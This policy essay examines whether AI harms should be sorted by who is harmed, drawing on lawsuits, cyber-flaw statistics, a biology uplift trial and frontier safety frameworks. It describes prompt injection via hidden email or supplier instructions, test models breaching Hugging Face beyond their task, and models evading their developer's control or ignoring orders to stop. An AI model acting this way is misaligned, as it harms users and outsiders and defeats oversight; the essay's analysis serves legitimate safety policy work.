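In one lawsuit over sexualised images, the victim is suing the company that made the image tool but not the users who prompted it. Those users directed the system, and the victim is an outside party. The maker is easier to sue, since victims often can't identify the users, who may also have no money.

Image editing is hard to place on one side of the line in advance. The tool is self-contained in that it changes nobody else's files or accounts, but whether it can hurt an outside party depends on whose photograph the user uploads. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it and a man who wants to humiliate a colleague could ask for almost the same edit.

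A narrower description makes a capability easier to classify. "Editing photographs" could endanger anyone or no one, while "making sexual pictures of a real person who hasn't agreed" almost always hurts an outside party. But the narrower phrase describes a use of the tool. The missing consent isn't a property of the model, and the model often can't detect it from the photograph. If developers keep narrowing their descriptions until each has only one kind of victim, they will end up with a list of uses rather than capabilities.

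### Harm that no user intended

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had developed the models and was also their user, because it was directing them. It meant no harm to Hugging Face, which was an outside party to the test. Weil's example of an agent that turned to identity theft was hypothetical, but this breach happened, and Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

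Sorting by capability works fairly well for this incident, because almost anyone would have classed skill at breaking into computer systems as a danger to outside parties. Sorting by use would have worked worse, because the model was being used in an internal test, which sounds like the safest thing a developer can do with a new model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident in lawsuits they filed in October 2026. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

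A stranger can also harm the user through prompt injection. For example, hidden instructions in an email could make an agent forward its user's bank statements. Someone classifying these capabilities beforehand would consider reading email harmless and sending email a danger to its recipients, and would miss the risk to the user.

When an outsider takes control of an agent, the outsider chooses the victim, so neither the developer nor the user can predict whether the harm will fall on the user or on outside parties. An attacker could ask the agent for the user's address book, for example, and spread the harm to everyone in it. In the purchasing example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a supplier's hidden instruction made the agent's owner lose money and a rival supplier lose sales.

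### When a user's consent counts

One reason for separating users from outside parties is that adults can accept risks to themselves. But several of the people in these lawsuits could not accept the risks or did not know what they were.

Children are the clearest case. Setzer was 14 and Raine was 16, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced another suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old. Nobody would say these boys validly agreed to a risk of death by accepting an app's terms. Their parents might in principle have agreed for them, but the eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims to parents and did too little to identify which users were children. If so, a parent's permission shouldn't count for much either.

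A rule for children would still leave out many of the deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing that gives the ages of five people whose families are suing over their deaths. Two were 16 and 17, and the other three were adults aged 23, 26 and 48.

Some adults use a chatbot when they are unable to judge it. In a case reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His diagnosis alone doesn't determine whether his consent counts, because most people with bipolar disorder run their own lives and would resent a chatbot that treated them as incapable. A person's state at the time is a better test. Someone may be well when they sign up and very ill three months later, so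 their consent can lapse without anyone withdrawing it.

If the allegations are true, there is a stronger reason to disregard consent in such cases. A user who agrees to a risk relies on their own judgment to notice when things go wrong, and a chatbot that confirms a delusion damages that judgment. The company then can't fairly say that the user accepted the danger.

Healthy adults can also lack the facts. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, and that she died. Even if she followed the schedule willingly, she presumably thought it was safe. That is different from knowingly accepting a risk of death, as some people do when they choose experimental surgery.

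Dependants are harder to place. If a father asks a chatbot how much medicine to give his toddler and follows a wrong answer, the child is hurt rather than the user. The father is entitled to make medical decisions for the child, but only for the child's good, and the child has not agreed to the risk. It seems right to protect the toddler as an outside party, even though the advice stayed within the family.

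Relatives can also suffer when the user dies. Garcia never used the chatbot that she blames for her son's death, so on a literal reading of the definition she is an outside party too. American law partly recognises this. A wrongful-death claim generally compensates relatives for their own loss, while a survival action continues the claim that the dead person could have brought. Both estates in the Soelberg case are bringing both kinds of claim. But if every bereaved relative counted as an outside party, almost every fatal harm to a user would also be classed as a harm to outside parties, and the distinction would be useless. A workable classification would classify each harm by who was injured first and record the relatives' losses separately.

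Children, people in crisis and users who don't know the risk need more protection than consenting adults, but they still differ from outside parties. A developer can help a suicidal user by changing the conversation, or protect a child by checking ages, but neither measure will do much for a stranger whom a calm adult is planning to hurt. Later sections cover how developers' rules and the law apply to these groups.

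### When small harms add up

The eight state lawsuits are mostly about harm to users, and some of it is small. The complaints mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking as well as suicide and violence. Suppose bad tax advice costs 200 million users $5 each. The total is $1 billion, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5, and many users will never notice the mistake.

When users' losses add up to a large total, the harm still falls on users rather than outside parties. But the large total weakens the argument for leaving them to look after themselves, because *k*, the share of a risk that buyers charge for, could be close to zero for a loss that nobody notices. A public authority then has good reason to act for them all.

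States have recently done so with social media. In August 2026, Meta settled with attorneys general from across the country, and separately with Texas, over alleged harm to minors and deception. It agreed to change Facebook and Instagram and could pay about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. The settlement suggests that harms to individual users can add up to something a company must take seriously, though it doesn't establish that Meta did what the states alleged.

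Other harms are public in a fuller sense because they spread beyond the users. If a chatbot made millions of people worse at weighing evidence, their neighbours would be affected by the verdicts and governments those people helped to choose. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and the states have only alleged harm to the users' own thinking. If it did happen, it would be wrong to classify overreliance as a harm to users, and each user's consent would be irrelevant.

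### Sorting something more specific

The best reply to all these cases is that developers should classify something closer to the harm instead of capabilities. They could classify uses (what a person is trying to do), permissions (which accounts and systems an agent may change), or deployments (the products in which a model works and the people those products serve).

| What to sort | A case it would handle well | A case it would miss |
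|---|---|---|
| Uses | A user who reveals a plan to attack strangers | Soelberg's conversations, if they looked like companionship |
| Permissions | An agent that could send payments from its owner's account | Dangerous advice, which needs no permissions |
| Deployments | A companion chatbot that is popular with teenagers | A general chatbot, which people use for almost everything |

It is largely right to classify how a capability is used and deployed rather than the capability itself. The same photo edit can be innocent or cruel, and a model becomes more dangerous to strangers when somebody connects it to an email account. WHO took a similar approach in 2020, when it asked laboratories to assess each piece of work instead of relying on the microbe's risk group.

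A court has already restricted one person's use of a model instead of restricting a capability. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered that his account stay blocked, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protects an outside party and leaves everyone else with full access to ChatGPT, which no label on the model could have done.

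The case also shows what sorting uses would require. The woman had to know that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT, and most victims won't know this. The judge also told OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. To find dangerous users before a victim complains, a developer would have to read or scan everyone's conversations.

Scanning would produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer scans a billion conversations, and in 1,000 of them somebody is planning violence. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 900 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand will be right. The developer could have people check the flagged conversations, but that is expensive, and most of the users whose conversations they read will have done nothing wrong.

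Permissions are much easier to record, because an agent either has the password to an account or doesn't. But they describe only what an agent is supposed to reach. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. The hijacked email agent, by contrast, stays within its permissions while it steals from its owner.

Sorting deployments intrudes less on privacy than sorting uses and covers more than permissions do. It would probably have identified the main danger at Character.AI, whose product let teenagers form attachments to chatbots. But it also moves much of the work from a few developers to thousands of deployers, many of them small firms with nobody qualified to do it. WHO could ask laboratories to assess their own work because laboratories employ people trained in biosafety. Making a deployer responsible may also achieve little if the deployer goes out of business. Character.AI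 filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

All three approaches also come too late for some decisions, because a developer has to choose what to train, what to test and how well to guard a model before anyone has used it. At that stage it can sort only capabilities, and it should assume that broad ones, such as conversation, image editing and browsing, put both users and outside parties at risk. It can relax that assumption for a particular product once it knows who will use the product and what the product can access, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this.

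## Does the distinction predict misuse better than a list of domains?

Before releasing a model, a developer can only guess which of its capabilities people will misuse. The developer could guard those whose harms fall on outside parties, or guard everything in a list of domains such as biology and cyber attack. Each choice is a forecast of misuse, so in principle we could wait a year and see which was more accurate.

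### What a fair test needs

Comparing the two rules requires a full list of what the model can do, including the capabilities nobody misuses. Incident databases record only misuse, so they can't show how many false alarms either rule would have raised. Someone then has to classify every capability under both rules before learning which ones caused harm, because hindsight would make either rule look more accurate than it was.

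A developer also has to define which outcomes count before the test begins. If only misuse counts, the breach of Hugging Face is excluded because nobody at OpenAI intended it, and a rule that flagged the models' hacking ability wouldn't be credited with predicting it. A developer that worries about such breaches should count them too.

The test must also give more weight to worse harms. Otherwise, a rule that catches nine email scams but misses an epidemic would score well.

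A developer could run this test fairly easily. Two teams could classify a new model's capabilities, one by whose systems the model acts on and the other by domain, and seal their answers. A year later, the developer could compare the answers with the misuse it had detected. In the studies of incident databases, researchers classified harms that had already happened, so they weren't testing predictions. The research on cyber attacks and biology described below was designed to answer other questions, so it provides only partial evidence.

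### Predicting misuse by definition

Misuse usually means harming somebody else, though there are exceptions, such as a person who asks how to make an illegal drug for their own use. A class called "capabilities that endanger outside parties" will therefore contain most misuse by definition, and knowing this is little help in predicting which capabilities will be misused.

A rule based on whose systems the AI acts on mostly avoids this problem. We can tell that sending an email changes someone else's inbox without knowing whether anyone will ever send a harmful one, and most actions on other people's systems, such as booking a table, are harmless. The rule is worth testing because it could turn out to predict misuse poorly.

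Domain lists are also slightly circular. Developers put cyberattacks on their lists partly because criminals were already breaking into computers, so a list written in 2026 will "predict" the misuse of 2025 well. A fair test would use a list the developer published before the year it is tested on.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model has 100 capabilities, and people misuse 10 of them. The outward-acting rule flags 40 capabilities, including 9 of the misused ones. A domain list flags 15, including 6 of the misused ones.

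| | Outward-acting rule | Domain list |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Misused capabilities caught | 9 | 6 |
| Misused capabilities missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 31 | 9 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 22.5% | 40% |
| Recall (share of misused capabilities caught) | 90% | 60% |

Flagging capabilities at random would give a precision of about 10%, so both rules are better than chance. The outward-acting rule misses fewer misused capabilities than the domain list but raises more false alarms.

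Choosing between the outward-acting rule and the domain list requires putting a dollar value on each kind of mistake. Suppose that each misused capability does $10 million of harm unless the developer flags it, and that flagging a harmless capability costs the public $1 million in lost benefits. The outward-acting rule prevents $90 million of harm and loses $31 million of benefits, for a net gain of $59 million. The domain list prevents $60 million of harm and loses $9 million of benefits, for a net gain of $51 million. The domain list would do better if each false alarm cost more than about $1.4 million.

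Suppose the one misuse the outward-acting rule misses is advice on growing a pathogen, which the domain list catches under biology. If the resulting epidemic would do $10 billion of harm, the domain list's net gain rises to about $10 billion while the outward-acting rule's stays at $59 million, even though precision and recall are unchanged for both.

With these prices, the domain list does better once the misuse that the outward-acting rule misses causes more than $18 million of harm. That is less than twice the average, so the misuse need not be a catastrophe. A catastrophe could just as easily be among the four misuses that the domain list misses, in which case the outward-acting rule would do far better. The pathogen is still a natural example, because the outward-acting rule excludes advice by design.

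A developer could combine the two rules by flagging every capability that either one flags. This would catch all 10 misused capabilities with 41 to 50 flags, depending on how many false alarms the rules share. At $1 million per false alarm, the combination beats either rule alone, with or without the epidemic.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Cyber attack is a good subject for a partial test, because an attacker needs two quite different skills that a domain list puts under one heading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of the weakness.

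Looking for flaws is usually self-contained, since anyone can search a copy of a program on their own computer. Using an exploit against a company's network is clearly outward-acting. Writing the exploit falls in between. Security teams write exploits to check that a flaw is real, and test them only on their own machines.

If the outward-acting rule is a good predictor, AI should be able to find many more flaws without causing an equal rise in attacks. This year has been close to an experiment on that question. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help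 of AI.

In VulnCheck's data, attacks grew much more slowly than published flaws. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws newly known to have been exploited rose 10%, to 495. The ratio of exploited to published flaws was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws in the report that researchers had found with AI, so a rule that predicted an attack on every AI-found flaw would have been wrong almost 99% of the time.

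Other organisations' figures differ, so the size of the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them depends heavily on whose count one uses. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them. But Google found that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

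The gap could also narrow with time, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. Garrity partly deals with this by counting only the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, so the surge in new flaws hadn't yet produced more quick attacks. But among all newly exploited flaws, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers are speeding up.

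The larger limitation is that VulnCheck tracks who found a flaw and whether anyone attacked it, but not whether the attacker used AI. Its figures support half of the prediction, that people seldom turn flaws found by AI into attacks, but they don't establish the other half, that people often misuse AI's ability to write exploits.

Epoch AI's study shows why a developer might want to separate the two skills anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was much better at both. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, which mostly measure exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

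The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. VulnCheck later credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws up to November 9, or about 0.5%, so most of the surge came from other people and other tools.

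A single score for "cyber" would have hidden this difference. Someone who read only that score might have worried about many newly discovered flaws, when the clearer change was in how easily the model could turn a known flaw into an attack. This is a reason to add the outward-acting distinction to the domain list but not to replace the list, because someone still has to recognise that the subject is hacking before dividing it into parts.

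Treating discovery as safe would also be a mistake. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which reproduces a report from Fortune, describes hackers who used an AI model to find and exploit a flaw that the software's developers didn't know about. They planned to attack many targets at once. Google says it may have stopped them, and it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. If their model had refused only to write exploits, it would still have found the flaw.

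Defenders also find flaws and write exploits. CSIS notes that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Restricting exploit writing would therefore also make the model less useful for defense.

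### Advice about biology

The outward-acting rule does worst where a model only gives advice and a person does the rest. Whether that matters depends on how much the advice helps, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Nobody taught them techniques or gave them a procedure. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

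AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did make more progress along the way. It was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.74 and 2.62. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it.

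The main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Developers have also released much stronger models since the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. It began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last few weeks. Participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

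Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. CSIS cites another study, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. CSIS also describes research published in August 2026 in which scientists used AI to generate thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them, of which 16 worked. That project required specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a great deal of laboratory work, so it is good evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do but weak evidence about novices.

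Taken alone, Hong and colleagues' result fits the outward-acting rule, because advice from mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists. But nobody in the trial was trying to hurt anyone, so it measured how useful the advice was, not how often people would misuse it. Severity matters even more. If a model's advice raises the chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million, as much as a typical misuse in the invented example. No trial with 153 people could detect an effect that small, so a developer can't use a null result to justify leaving biology unguarded.

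### Misuse that developers have detected

Developers that run models on their own servers can sometimes watch misuse as it happens. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two covert propaganda campaigns. Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, while local employees did genuine research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. Iranian operators posed as journalists and placed almost 100 articles under false names.

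OpenAI had reported two other cases in August. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index flattering to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, who used the chatbot for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams.

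This table applies both rules to these cases and to the hackers that Google reported. The domain list is typical and covers biology, cyber attack and persuasion.

| Misuse | What the AI helped with | Does the outward-acting rule flag it? | Does the domain list flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports and fake documents | No | The fake documents, under persuasion |
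| Iranian false journalists | Articles and comments | No | Yes, under persuasion |
| Russian campaign using a supposed Israeli institute | Social media posts | No | Yes, under persuasion |
| Cambodian scams | Deceiving victims | No, if a person sends the messages | Only if persuasion includes fraud |
| Hackers reported by Google | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | Yes, for the exploiting | Yes, under cyber attack |

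The outward-acting rule does badly because most of these people used AI to write and did the rest themselves. Sorting by who is harmed would catch every case, since propaganda and fraud target outsiders, but mostly because of how misuse is defined. A defender of the distinction must therefore choose between a version that is nearly always right by definition and one that could be informative but misses many cases.

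Neither the distinction nor a list of domains would flag what the Russian operators in Latin America mainly did with ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly wrote reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to make campaign material. Millions of office workers also use chatbots to write reports for their bosses, so a classification that flagged report writing would be useless. OpenAI had to identify the operators by other means.

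Five cases are too few to settle which rule is better, and these five probably make the domain list look better than it is. OpenAI builds tools to detect covert influence campaigns, so it is likely to find more of them than of misuse it isn't looking for. Its reports also don't include how many harmless accounts used the same capabilities, so we can't calculate either rule's precision. And a developer can't monitor people who run a published model on their own computers, which is how many fake nude images are made. Making such an image is self-contained and doesn't fit under biology, cyber attack or persuasion, so both rules would miss one of the most familiar kinds of misuse.

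### Predicting misuse from the people who might do it

Both rules are based on the capability, not on who uses it. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) instead start from a particular system and a particular misuse. They ask whether the system could be used this way at all, how well it would work, and whether people actually do so.

When Goldstein and Sastry ask how well a misuse of AI would work, they compare it with the alternatives. A chatbot adds little danger if it gives a terrorist the same instructions as a web search. They criticise a 2023 exercise in which students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well without a chatbot. Hong and colleagues included an internet group, which allows this kind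 of comparison for laboratory work.

Misuse also depends on cost and reliability. Criminals may rarely use a model that can write excellent malicious software if it is expensive, fails half the time and does no better than the tools they already have. Neither an outward-acting label nor a domain heading includes this information.

Forecasts can still fail, because people don't always misuse a technology the way an analyst would. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. They also imagine researchers testing whether a model can help terrorists design a new chemical, then finding that terrorists use it to choose a time and place for an attack. Two years later, Florida authorities said that ChatGPT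 had given the accused university gunman similar information.

Any scheme that classifies capabilities in advance has this problem. Goldstein and Sastry propose continuing to monitor real use and using the findings to change what developers test next, so that a mistaken forecast doesn't last for years.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, are less concerned with whether misuse will happen than with whether a restriction is worth its cost. Nearly every restriction on bad uses also hinders some good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it by multiplying two ratios:

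*Value Ratio* = (number of misuses / number of good uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a good use)

*Targetedness Ratio* = (share of misuses flagged / share of good uses flagged) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on good uses)

The higher the product, the stronger the case for the restriction. In the invented example without the epidemic, if we treat each capability as a single use and assume that a flag blocks it completely, the Value Ratio is (10 / 90) × ($10 million / $1 million), or about 1.1.

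| | Outward-acting rule | Domain list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misuses flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of good uses flagged | 34% | 10% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 2.6 | 6 |
| Product of the two ratios | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The outward-acting rule prevented $2.90 of harm for each dollar of benefits lost, and the domain list prevented $6.70. The list is therefore more efficient, but the outward-acting rule had the larger net gain, $59 million against $51 million. A developer that can tolerate only a few false alarms should prefer the list, while one that mainly wants to reduce total damage might accept the broader rule.

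The formula's averages can mislead badly when one misuse is far worse than the others. Including the $10 billion epidemic raises the average harm per misuse to about $1 billion and the outward-acting rule's score from 2.9 to about 290, even though the rule missed the epidemic. To avoid this, a developer would have to enter a much smaller figure for the rule's effect on misuse or analyse catastrophic misuses separately.

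Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when later defences are weak, the possible harm is large and the restriction can be precise. They would restrict AI tools that predict which chemicals are poisonous, because it is very hard to protect people once somebody has released a poison. They find fraudulent emails a harder case, because a developer can't easily tell them from marketing emails, and email providers can still filter out some of them after they are sent. The outward-acting rule would lead to nearly the opposite result, since it would flag a tool that sends email and ignore one that predicts poisons.

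CSIS focuses on how far a particular person or group is from being able to cause a particular harm. It compares the resources they already have to the lower rungs of a ladder, with AI adding more rungs until they can reach the harm. A novice who wants a nuclear weapon still has no enriched uranium after reading the best possible explanation of how to enrich it. A government with engineers and a civilian nuclear industry has much less left to do, so giving it the same explanation could be more dangerous.

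Cyber attack and biology look so different in the evidence partly because most steps in a cyber attack take place on computers, so an AI agent can carry out many of them itself. After a chatbot gives advice about biology, a person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Knowing whether a capability is outward-acting therefore helps us estimate how many steps a person must still take to cause harm, because an agent that can act removes some of them. But the distinction doesn't account for the skills and resources a person already has, and an experienced virologist might need only one piece of advice.

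All three approaches are methods of analysis with no track record of forecasting, so we can't say how much better they would do than a simple rule. They also take a lot of work. CSIS wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, which would mean 800 measurements for 100 capabilities. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks to compare novices with and without AI in a single field.

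Developers therefore need a way to decide, with little effort, which capabilities to study closely. A false alarm does less damage at that stage than in a decision about access, because it wastes a test but doesn't deprive anyone of a useful product. The outward-acting rule's 31 false alarms would be easier to accept, but the developer would still have to add dangerous advice to the list separately.

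## How do frontier safety frameworks treat users and outside parties?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, which they use to choose which capabilities to study closely. Each framework lists the capabilities the company considers most dangerous and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. All three companies organise their lists by domain rather than by victim, but almost all the harms they describe would fall on outside parties.

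### The frameworks in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three main domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI puts a capability on this list only if the risk passes five tests:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to the harm
- OpenAI can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars
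- nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools, such as those of 2021
- people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to remedy it

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one unreleased model breached Hugging Face and another, Astra, seemed to have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

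Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions matched each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes reports on the risks of its models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

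Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. It sets "critical capability levels". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as levels where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

The companies don't state who the victims would be, so the last column of this table is an inference from the harms they describe.

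| Framework | Domains | What gets a domain onto the list | Who would mostly suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five tests, including thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Outside parties |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misalignment | Catastrophic risk | Outside parties |
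| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Heightened risk of severe harm | Outside parties, and users in the case of manipulation |

OpenAI and Anthropic are much more precise about who would cause the harm. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology, "High", covers helping novices make known weapons, and "Critical" includes helping experts make new ones. In 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models that do damage by themselves. The user therefore appears in these documents mainly as a possible attacker.

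Sometimes the user is the developer. In its August report, Anthropic argues that several kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own internal use of its models than through customers' use. If a model caused a catastrophe during internal use, Anthropic would be both its developer and its user, as OpenAI was when its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Why large harms are mostly harms to outsiders

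OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't exclude users. If a chatbot had a billion users and contributed to the suicide of one in 250,000 of them over a year, that would be 4,000 deaths, enough to meet the definition's threshold of "thousands of people".

The risk would probably still fail OpenAI's other tests. The deaths would come one at a time, and the company could change the model after the first few. People could push each other towards suicide long before chatbots existed, so OpenAI might decide the harm wasn't new. An engineered virus passes these tests much more easily, because it could infect thousands of outside parties before anyone had a treatment.

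Sudden disasters are therefore more likely to meet the tests, and they mostly harm people who had nothing to do with the model. An exception would be a faulty update that gave millions of users the same fatal medical advice in one afternoon, which could be severe enough to meet the tests.

Most harms to outside parties are also far too small to qualify. Suzanne Adams's death, the Florida State University shooting and every deepfake scam in the incident databases fall below OpenAI's threshold, as do the suicides of users. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. That is sensible for a framework about catastrophes, but it means that a capability's absence from the list is no evidence that it is safe for users or outside parties.

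### What the official definitions count

OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, because California and the European Union define serious risk in their own ways. The document includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Both figures are far below those in the Preparedness Framework.

| Definition | How much harm | What else it requires |
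|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The four other tests |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident involving particular kinds of conduct by a model |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number, but a significant impact on the EU market | A link to the most advanced general-purpose models, and effects that can spread widely |
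| NIST's draft guidance on misuse | No number | Deliberate misuse |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | |

None of these definitions depends on whether the victims used the model, though the extra requirements make some harms to users much less likely to count.

California's law covers three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and evading the control of its developer or user. Bad tax advice is none of these, so it wouldn't qualify even if it cost 200 million users $6 each, or $1.2 billion in total. But if an agent ignored its owner's instructions to stop and destroyed $2 billion of the owner's property,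 that could qualify even though no one else lost anything.

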